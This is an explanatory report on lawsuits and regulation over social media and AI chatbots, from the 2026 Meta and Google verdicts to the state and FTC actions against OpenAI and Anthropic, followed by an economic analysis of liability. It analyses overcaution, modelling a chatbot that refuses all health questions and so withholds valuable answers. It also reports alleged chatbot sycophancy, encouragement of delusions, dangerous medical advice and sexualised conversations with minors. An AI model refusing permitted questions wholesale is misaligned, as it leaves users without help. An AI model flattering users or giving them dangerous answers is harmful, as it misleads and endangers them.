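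On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages and held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

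The companies had fought hardest over causation. They pointed to abuse Kaley had suffered at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. But the jurors only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which is also the test in the California cases against OpenAI. The verdict suggests that a jury can accept a product as one cause among several, even when the others are serious. That should encourage families like the Raines, whose son had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. Kaley's case was easier, however, because she could tell the jury herself how the apps had affected her, and nobody could argue that a suicide had broken the causal link.

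The jury found negligence, which doesn't require a product, although Michigan Public describes the verdict as the first to treat social media apps as defective products. The verdict therefore does little to help a claimant who needs a court to accept that a chatbot is a product.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she also rejected a First Amendment defence. Both companies had already said they would appeal.

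Six million dollars is trivial for either company. The verdict matters because about 2,000 similar suits were pending. The same award in each would come to $12 billion, though that is probably far too high an estimate. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026), said the claimants' lawyers had thousands of cases to choose from and called this one "probably an exceptionally strong case".

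### What a state has to prove

Under a state's consumer protection statute, a private plaintiff normally has to show a loss, and often that she relied on the deceptive statement. A state suing in its own name usually has to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. The state can ask for a court order and a civil penalty for each violation.

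A state also avoids most of the obstacles that keep private claims from reaching a judgment. It never accepted the company's terms of use, so the arbitration clause and the $100 cap don't bind it. It doesn't have to wait for victims to discover the harm, and it can add up losses that are each too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The people who were harmed may receive none of the civil penalties, but those penalties add as much to the company's expected liability as equal payments to users would.

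New Mexico used this route against Meta, suing in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state deliberately avoided treating the company as a publisher of other people's content. The state accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act.

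The jury then had to count the violations. According to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told the jurors to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

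75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million.

For comparison, Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The instruction reintroduced something like a reliance requirement, but only as an estimate for a whole group, so no teenager had to testify that she had read and believed Meta's safety claims.

Penalties of this kind grow with the number of users, so they can be enormous for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In a later case brought by several states, Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts considered this unlikely, if not impossible.

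### Harm across a population

New Mexico also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. A typical example is polluting a river that everybody fishes in. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this claim without a jury in May and ruled for the state on 6 August 2026. Meta had compared itself to a factory that could be told to stop polluting but not to shut down. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention, screening and treatment over five years, which brought the total to $942 million.

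The state's evidence on causation would have failed in most individual cases. One of its experts estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. A young person suing with no other evidence would need 50%. But the state could present the figure as a share of the harm to everyone, and Biedscheid reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market. Meta's experts had testified that studies do not establish that social media causes such harm, but he found their approach too narrow.

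A similar claim could make a chatbot developer pay for harm that no single user can prove, and it might cover harm from medical advice. Biedscheid cited *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere* (1940) to show that a nuisance need not involve land. In that case, New Mexico's Supreme Court held that unskilled medical practice can be a public nuisance because it endangers a whole community. A state could argue that a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of people also endangers a community, although the company would reply that a chatbot does not practise medicine.

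Biedscheid was more cautious about redesigning the product and declined to order changes to endless scrolling and autoplay. He reasoned that a rule for one company could unreasonably harm its ability to compete, and might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment because these features affect how content is presented. He left such rules to legislators.

Biedscheid did order Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. The company had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as instructed, but he found harmful use by teenagers and others "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He would probably have rejected OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. His order restricts what a chatbot may say, but free speech objections to it are relatively weak because it concerns sexual conversations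 with children. An order to stop giving adults inaccurate health information would face stronger objections.

The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the new safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and the company has said it will appeal.

### Meta settles with the states

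A larger case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in 2023, and the court heard the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey first. The states accused the company of designing features that harmed young users, misleading the public about the danger, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial ended after eight days, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states.

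Meta may never pay part of that sum. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that about $5.3 billion depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount. The condition addresses Biedscheid's worry that restricting one company may simply send its users to another.

Even the full $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to the product may cost more, since Meta earns money from the time people spend on it. According to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor will check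 compliance, and an injunction will forbid Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features.

The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it, and News From The States reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. EPIC, a privacy group, says the settlement left thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place and that the states' claims relied heavily on internal research and messages they obtained from Meta through discovery.

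Four of those school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, have since lost. In November 2026, a California appeal court refused to revive their negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*), although a nuisance theory had worked for the state in New Mexico. The decision doesn't stop injured users such as Kaley from suing, but it is a bad sign for institutions that bear the cost of other people's injuries, such as a hospital that treats patients whom a chatbot has misled.

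### Eleven states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that these eight states use the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, which should make the suits much cheaper to run. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is far smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

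Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses them of breaking consumer protection law with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Texas wants the court to impose penalties and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

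Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and is asking for at least $2.035 billion. The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, was responding to incidents across the country and said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A private claimant could not sue on that basis, because she must have been injured herself.

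OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. It concedes that no system can be perfect, promises further safeguards, and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This response addresses the allegations about children better than the allegation that OpenAI misled adults about how far they could trust ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a court deciding whether OpenAI was liable in any of the states' suits.

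### What OpenAI said and what ChatGPT said

The states' complaints combine allegations about OpenAI's own statements with allegations about ChatGPT's answers and design. The legal difficulties are different for each:

| Allegation | Example | Main use in a state's case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misdescribed the product | ChatGPT is safe for children, or "trustworthy and reliable" | Deceptive practice | Some claims may be too vague to be false |
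| OpenAI misdescribed its priorities | It would devote more of its computing power to safety research | Deceptive practice | A broken promise may have been sincere when the company made it |
| ChatGPT gave harmful answers | Dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions | Evidence that the safety claims were false | A few bad answers may not be typical |
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly | Flattery, imitation of human emotion, weak age checks | Unfair practice | Flattery and emotion consist of words, which may be protected speech |

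According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states are mainly challenging OpenAI's safety claims. They can therefore use ChatGPT's worst answers as evidence without proving that each one was the company's own statement, that somebody at OpenAI knew it was false, or that it caused an injury. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for a 13-year-old, a state can try to show that the chatbot regularly helped 13-year-olds to harm themselves. People wrote and approved the safety claim, so the problem that defeats most fraud claims over chatbots doesn't arise. The First Amendment is also a weaker defence, since it gives little protection to misleading advertising.

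Specific claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. "Trustworthy and reliable" may be puffery, especially next to a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but an age rating or a promise about parental controls is more concrete. Oregon alleges that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that children can easily bypass its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to an underage user's account, although its rules require this. Investigators can test such claims by opening an account and typing a few messages.

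The states' approach may not make chatbots more truthful, because a company sued for deception can change its advertising instead of its chatbot. Suppose a pharmacy advertises that its assistant's answers are reliable, and one in fifty is wrong about a dangerous drug interaction. If a state sues, the pharmacy can improve the assistant or delete the word "reliable", which is cheaper. Deleting the word may still do some good, because customers who know the error rate can check the answers or shop elsewhere, but the assistant will keep making the same mistakes.

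A claim that a practice is unfair goes further because it attacks the product itself, not just the company's description of it. Oregon alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unconscionable as well as misleading. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) describes the state's belief that ChatGPT's human-like design draws children into emotional dependence. The eight states similarly treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and keep them engaged. A court order requiring OpenAI to reduce sycophancy would address one known source of falsehoods, but the court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's tendency to agree with people is a design feature, like endless scrolling, or part of the content it produces.

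### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the United States. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations by the two companies. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

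Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

An investigation may end without an accusation. But the agency can demand documents and testimony before it sues, whereas a private claimant usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. An investigation can therefore reveal what a company knew about its chatbot's errors even if no user sues.

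### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a social media company, a chatbot developer produces the words itself, which weakens the Section 230 defence that kept posts and videos out of the jury's deliberations in Kaley's case. If a ChatGPT case goes to trial, OpenAI will struggle to argue that jurors should disregard the conversation. They could see exactly what the chatbot told a teenager in his last hours, which is likely to affect them more than evidence about notifications.

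The same difference may strengthen the First Amendment defence. Kuhl could uphold the verdict against Meta and Google partly because the jury had judged features rather than content. A verdict against OpenAI based on what ChatGPT wrote could lead an appeal court to decide whether the First Amendment protects those words. To avoid this, claimants could focus on aspects of ChatGPT that resemble Instagram's features, such as age checks, parental alerts and the lack of an automatic cutoff for long conversations. But a case about parental alerts would not help an adult like Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice.

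The evidence differs too. New Mexico could use health surveys covering a decade in which nearly every teenager was on social media. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022, and its use has grown alongside everything else that affects young people's mental health, so estimates of its harm to the population will probably be less certain for some years. Harm to an individual user is easier to trace with ChatGPT. Kaley's lawyers had to connect years of scrolling with her depression, while lawyers with a chat log can link a particular answer to what the user did next.

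OpenAI has also published some of the evidence against itself. The states suing Meta needed discovery to obtain much of Meta's internal research, but OpenAI publicly explained how it came to release a sycophantic update in April 2025. A state could use that account to argue that the flattery resulted from a design decision. If OpenAI loses a lawsuit because of what it published, other developers may publish less.

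One March verdict was about compulsive use, and the other was about what Meta had said about child safety. Neither concerned a false answer that a platform itself gave to a user's question, so neither gives a developer much reason to correct a plausible mistake about a drug.

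## How would effective liability change what a company releases?

A company has a financial reason to correct a plausible mistake about a drug if the correction costs less than the liability it avoids. Today it often costs more, because so few claims end in payment. If claims reliably succeeded, large companies would probably adopt many safeguards they now skip. But some would stop answering useful questions instead, depending partly on which legal rule the courts applied.

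### What a safeguard is worth

A company's expected liability can be written as H × q, where H is the total harm and q is the share the company pays. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and in one year its false answers cause 100 injuries that cost the victims $2 million each, so H is $200 million. A safeguard would prevent all 100 injuries and cost $50 million, of which $10 million is engineering and $40 million is revenue lost because the safer chatbot is slower and flatters people less. These figures and those in later examples are invented.

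If q is 2%, the company expects to pay $4 million. It won't spend $50 million to save $4 million, even though the safeguard would spare its users $200 million in harm. The safeguard pays for itself only if

q × $200 million > $50 million, so q > 25%.

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005) makes the same comparison more generally. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that spending, and h the harm an accident causes. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company that has to pay for all the harm bears that whole cost, so it chooses the amount of care that minimises it. A company that pays only the share q of the harm minimises x + q × p(x)h instead, and so spends too little on care.

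The share is low because a claim can fail at several points, and the losses multiply:

| Step | Weak liability | Stronger liability |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who discover the chatbot's role | 20% | 60% |
| Of those, victims who make a claim | 25% | 60% |
| Of those, victims who win or settle | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the loss they recover | 80% | 90% |
| q (all four multiplied) | 2% | 26% |

With weak liability, a legal change that made every claim succeed would raise q only from 2% to 4%. A ruling that chatbots are products might therefore change companies' behaviour less than people expected from the publicity. q could rise further, though, because lawyers take more cases when they expect to win. The company also has to pay its own lawyers. With weak liability, five victims make a claim, and if each claim costs $1 million to defend, the company's total bill rises from $4 million to $9 million,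 which is still far less than the price of the safeguard.

Now suppose the chatbot causes 10 million losses of $20 each. H is again $200 million, but almost nobody will sue over $20. If one victim in a thousand went to small claims court and won, the company would pay $200,000, or 0.1% of the harm. A class action could raise q greatly, but only in the unusual case where the chatbot gave every customer the same wrong answer, such as a false refund rule.

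Shavell's survey shows how much can be lost when suing costs more than it recovers. In one of his examples, a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1%. The injurer would take the precaution if the victim were sure to sue, but suing would cost the victim $200. The victim therefore doesn't sue, the injurer doesn't take the precaution, and the victim loses $100. If the victim always sued, the average total cost, including legal fees, would be only $4.

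Customers can sometimes discipline a company without suing. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners knew how risky each restaurant was, the dirty ones would have to improve or lose customers. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for a cleaner kitchen, so it has no reason to clean it. Chatbot users are in a similar position with the plausible falsehoods that concerned Burtell and Woodside. The problem is worse for someone a chatbot defames, because that person may not be a customer.

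The evidence from other industries is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on product safety. In theoretical models, liability can improve a product more when customers cannot see how safe it is, but Trout also cites evidence that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety. Burtell and Woodside's prediction is therefore most plausible for errors that users can't detect.

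### Making successful claims cost more

Courts could compensate for the missing claims by increasing the damages in the successful ones. If a company pays for only a share q of the harm, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the full amount:

q × (1/q) × H = H.

Suppose two of the 100 injured users win full compensation, so q is 2% and the multiplier is 50. Each of the two would receive $100 million instead of $2 million. The company would expect to pay $200 million, so it would buy the $50 million safeguard.

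Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts trying to deter harm should ordinarily award extra damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They would award them against a company that dumps toxic waste at night, but not against one that causes harm in plain sight. The same reasoning would justify multiplying damages by more for bad medical advice in a private conversation than for a false accusation that thousands of people can read in a search summary.

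American courts instead focus on how badly the defendant behaved when they set punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely reach ten times the compensation. At nine times, each successful claimant in the example would receive $20 million in total. The company would expect to pay $40 million, which is still less than the safeguards cost. State caps can reduce the amount further. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that such caps made punitive awards smaller but did not affect how often courts made them.

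The California jury in Kaley's case against Meta and Google awarded as much in punitive damages as in compensation, doubling the total. Doubling damages makes up for uncompensated harm only if companies already pay for about half of all harm of that kind.

Courts would also have to estimate q, and a mistake could make the company pay far too little or far too much. If the true share is 2% but a court assumes 10%, it multiplies damages by only ten, and the company again expects to pay $40 million for $200 million of harm. If a court multiplies by 50, which is correct for a 2% share, but publicity encourages more victims to sue and q rises to 10%, the company would pay $1 billion for the same harm.

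A large punitive award gives the claimant far more than she lost. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) treats this windfall as a necessary consequence of existing approaches to punitive damages. The prospect of a windfall could also attract weak claims. Civil penalties like those New Mexico won against Meta avoid the windfall because the money goes to the state.

Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often fail to punish the employees who were at fault, because shareholders and customers bear the cost. This is a good objection to using the damages as punishment but a weaker one to using them as a deterrent, since shareholders who lose money can pressure the managers who decide what to release.

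### Negligence and strict liability

The examples so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care if every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes. A strictly liable company takes every worthwhile precaution to avoid paying for preventable harm, and a company facing negligence claims takes the same precautions because doing so frees it from liability.

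Strict liability and negligence produce different results when careful companies still cause some harm. Suppose a more realistic safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $150 million of the $200 million in harm, while nothing affordable can prevent the other $50 million. If every victim sues, a company that has adopted the safeguard pays $50 million in damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

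That difference affects how widely the company offers its chatbot. The remaining harm averages $5 for each of the 10 million users. Suppose the company could attract another 5 million users, earn $3 from each and cause the same average harm. Under negligence it would earn $15 million from expanding and would not have to pay for the $25 million in harm to the new users. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $10 million, so it would not expand.

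Shavell makes the same point about taxis. If drivers are liable only when they are careless, fares don't include the cost of the accidents that careful drivers still cause, so people take too many taxis. Strict liability adds that cost to the fare, which helps even when customers underestimate the risk. It doesn't solve the problem when the risk is death, because money can't compensate the customer. His analysis also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing, but lawsuits over chatbots are expensive.

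Strict liability can also affect whether a company releases a system at all. Suppose a system would earn $120 million and cause $200 million of harm that no affordable safeguard could prevent. A strictly liable company would hold it back if q were above 60%. A company facing only negligence claims would probably release it, unless a court considered the release itself careless. The judge in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI rejected a similar argument that the release was careless.

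Strict liability has another advantage when courts can't see what a company did. A court can find out whether a pharmacy's AI assistant checks its answers against drug labels, but it would struggle to decide how many examples of dangerous drug combinations the developer should have included in the training data. A company facing negligence claims has little reason to pay for precautions that a court will overlook, while a strictly liable company benefits from any precaution that prevents an injury.

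All of these advantages shrink if few victims recover anything. When q is 2%, strict liability for the remaining harm costs the company only 10 cents per user, so it would accept the extra 5 million users.

Negligence may even work better than strict liability in that situation. Shavell's basic model assumes that a careless company is liable for the whole $200 million and a careful one for nothing. The $20 million safeguard then pays for itself once q is above 10%. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the company's liability only by the $150 million of harm it prevents, so q has to exceed about 13%. But negligence loses this advantage if courts exclude the injuries that would have happened even with the safeguard, as the usual causation test requires. Claimants also have to prove carelessness, which probably makes q lower under negligence.

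*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American strict product liability has drifted towards negligence for defects in design and warnings. Most complaints about chatbots concern these defects, and claimants generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Courts do apply true strict liability to some activities, such as using explosives, but they usually require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. That requirement would probably exclude a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, although such wide use is also why its total harm could be large.

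### Companies that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a company that can't afford to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 who could cause a $100,000 accident. The injurer can't lose more than $30,000, so has no more reason to prevent this accident than one costing $30,000.

Suppose a start-up with $10 million offers a chatbot that gives advice about drugs, and there is a 5% chance that an error in its system will cause $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, and a safety check costing $1 million would prevent it. But the start-up can't lose more than the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is at most $500,000, and it skips the check.

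Larger damages would not change the decision of a company that can't pay even the ordinary amount. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who are never brought to court from those who can't pay. Multiplying damages helps only with the first group. Large developers mostly benefit from not being sued, and Trout notes that insolvency matters for rich companies only in very large catastrophes. Small deployers may benefit both from not being sued and from being unable to pay. Amir and colleagues describe AI legal advice as a clear example, since a start-up with little money can advise thousands of people, and one systematic error could harm them all.

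The start-up is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the risk were annual, a fair price for $100 million of cover would be $5 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the start-up could not have paid itself. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage found strong evidence that companies unable to pay for it take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can improve their behaviour.

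Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can check a company's precautions and charge less for good ones. Otherwise, Shavell warns, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. The law could instead ban companies with too few assets, but that would also remove small companies whose services do more good than harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, includes inability to pay and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit among the main factors in choosing between liability and direct safety rules. Both favour safety rules for a poorly funded company whose users rarely discover its mistakes.

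Another remedy is to make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it can control. If a developer had to pay for the harm a start-up did with its model, the developer could demand safety tests before selling access, or refuse to sell. The developer would also face many more lawsuits, including some over mistakes it could not have prevented. This remedy wouldn't cover a start-up that downloaded an open model, because the developer can't control what the start-up does with the copy.

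### Developers, deployers and insurers

When a pharmacy's AI assistant gives dangerous advice, both the developer and the pharmacy may have been able to prevent the harm. The developer could have trained the model to express doubt, and the pharmacy could have made the assistant consult drug labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle of accident economics, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce the harm, any company that faces no liability will probably do too little to prevent it.

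Contracts can move the cost after the law has assigned it. The developer's terms might require the pharmacy to reimburse it for any damages. The shopper did not sign that contract, so it doesn't stop her from suing the developer. If she wins, the developer pays her and then demands the money from the pharmacy, so the developer bears the cost only if the pharmacy is bankrupt. Such an agreement can leave the developer with little reason to improve its model for customers who can afford to reimburse it.

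Prices can also shift the cost of accidents between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice. In the main model, only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer still has some reason to improve safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it bargains with each agency separately and receives only part of what the improvement is worth to them.

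Suppose an improvement would cost the developer $5 million and save 100 agencies $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. If the developer could recover only 40% of that through higher fees, it would get back $4 million, less than the improvement costs, so it doesn't make the improvement. Each agency may then spend $80,000 on its own safeguard, or $8 million in total. Customers are equally safe, but the agencies have spent $3 million more than the developer would have.

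Tsoy finds that making the developer liable leads to a similar result, because the developer can pass the cost on through its fees. This assumes that both sides can foresee the liability and negotiate over it. But a small pharmacy usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and a bankrupt pharmacy can't reimburse anybody. So which company the law holds liable probably matters more in practice than in the model.

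Courts can also divide the damages, but a fixed split gives both companies too little reason to act. If each has to pay half of a $100,000 loss, neither will spend $60,000 to prevent it. Dividing damages by fault works better. If the pharmacy took reasonable care and the developer did not, the developer has to pay the full $100,000, so it has reason to spend the $60,000. A Colorado law passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers by their relative responsibility in some discrimination suits over automated decisions, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues.

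Insurance turns an uncertain future payment into a regular premium. A company still has an incentive to be careful if the premium depends on its precautions. If an insurer charges $3 million to cover an assistant that doesn't consult drug labels and $1 million to cover one that does, a pharmacy will pay $500,000 to add the check. If the insurer charges everyone $2 million, the pharmacy saves nothing on premiums by adding it.

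Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is optimistic that insurers can help, but mainly with rare catastrophes. He sees less room for them to improve everyday product safety, where customers and ordinary liability already have some influence. He also describes cases in which insurers encouraged box-ticking or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information. Insurers also can't make chatbots safer if their policies exclude chatbot claims.

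### When refusing is cheaper than answering

A company can avoid liability for bad medical advice by giving no medical advice. Suppose users get $500 million of value from the chatbot's answers to health questions, for instance because some see a doctor sooner. Most use the free version, so refusing these questions would cost the company only $30 million in revenue. The available safeguard is again the realistic one, which costs $20 million and leaves $50 million of harm. The company's total costs, in millions of dollars, would be:

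| Company's choice | Strict liability, q = 2% | Strict liability, q = 100% | Negligence, q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without the safeguard | 4 | 200 | 150 |
| Answer with the safeguard | 21 | 70 | 20 |
| Refuse health questions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cheapest choice | No safeguard | Refuse | Safeguard |

The negligence column counts only the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. The company leaves the chatbot as it is when liability is weak, but stops answering under fully effective strict liability. That takes the hesitation that Burtell and Woodside predicted too far, because it prevents $200 million of harm but deprives users of answers worth $500 million.

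The company makes this mistake because it pays for the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit. When a chatbot leads someone to see a doctor in time, its developer gets no share of what that was worth to the patient. Someone who received no answer rarely has a legal claim. Amir and colleagues raise a similar concern about legal advice, since many people who use AI for it can't afford a lawyer and might otherwise get no help.

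A negligence rule solves the problem in this example because a company that adopts the safeguard owes nothing for the remaining harm. But that depends on courts recognising reasonable care. If they wrongly made a careful company pay more than a fifth of the remaining $50 million in harm, refusing would again be cheaper. Companies that can't predict what a court will consider reasonable may therefore be more cautious than the law is meant to make them.

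Competition also discourages excessive caution. If users switched to a rival that answered their questions, raising the lost revenue from $30 million to $80 million, the company would choose the safeguard even under strict liability. The risk of excessive caution is therefore greatest for subjects that matter a lot to users but bring in little revenue. No liability rule fully solves that problem, because liability makes companies pay for harm but doesn't reward them for helping users.

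The concern that liability would make companies too cautious is a weaker argument against modest improvements in redress. When companies pay for only a few percent of the harm they cause, they are much more likely to take too little care than too much. They may still overreact to a few well-publicised deaths by making their models refuse to discuss whole subjects, while failing to fix common but less visible errors.

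### Missing evidence and cheap warnings

Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own mistakes. In the original example, H is $200 million and a $50 million safeguard would prevent all of it. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal the dangerous answers. Without the test, claimants struggle to prove anything, so q is 2% and the company expects to pay $4 million. With the test results in the company's files, q rises to 30%, and the company expects to pay $60 million unless it buys the safeguard. Testing and fixing the problem would cost $51 million, so the company is better off not testing.

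Courts can remove that advantage. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging system. A court could apply the same reasoning to safety tests and assume that a test the company should have run would have revealed the problem. If q were then 30% with or without the test, the company would do better to spend $51 million on testing and fixing the problem than to face an expected bill of $60 million. Strict liability also helps because the claimant doesn't have to prove what the company knew, though she may still need the company's records to prove a defect.

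Warnings create a similar problem. Suppose q is 30%, so the $50 million safeguard would save the company $60 million. The company instead adds a warning, which costs almost nothing. If the warning sways courts and q falls to 10%, the company expects to pay only $20 million, so the safeguard is no longer worth buying, even though all 100 injuries may still happen. Amir and colleagues describe AI legal services doing something comparable by calling their advice "legal information" or "self-help".

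The remedy is to give a company credit only for the injuries that its warning prevents. If the warning prevents ten of the 100, the harm falls to $180 million and the expected liability to $54 million, so the $50 million safeguard is still worth buying. A company could measure the warning's effect by showing it to some users but not others and comparing how many in each group check the answer elsewhere. If the company claims in court that the warning made users safer, the judge could reasonably ask to see the results.

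## Have lawsuits already changed how companies build and release chatbots?

AI companies have changed their chatbots many times since Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and they announced some of the changes on the day a lawsuit was filed. Most of the changes protect children or people at risk of suicide. Few make a chatbot's statements more accurate, and the quickest reaction to a falsehood followed a senator's letter rather than a lawsuit. Lawsuits seem to have sped up some safety features, but companies have so far shown little sign of the hesitation that Burtell and Woodside predicted.

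### Two years of changes

| Date | Change | Nearby events | Likeliest main cause | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a suicide-prevention pop-up and stricter filters for minors | Garcia sues the same day | Lawsuit | Self-harm, minors |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | A second suit, days earlier | First lawsuit and its publicity | Minors |
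| August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls and better safeguards in long conversations | The Raines sue the same day | Lawsuit and publicity, for the timing | Self-harm, minors |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Senate hearing, federal inquiry | Lawsuit and regulators | Minors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's responses to distress | Work already under way | Mixed | Self-harm, delusions, dependence |
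| October 2025 | Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio | A senator complains of defamation | Political pressure | Falsehood |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | New state law, Senate bill, federal inquiry, lawsuits | Regulators and lawsuits | Minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction | More lawsuits | Mixed, partly commercial | Minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Few remaining users, many lawsuits | Unclear | Sycophancy, indirectly |
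| May 2026 | OpenAI introduces alerts to a trusted contact | Suits over adults' deaths | Mixed | Self-harm |

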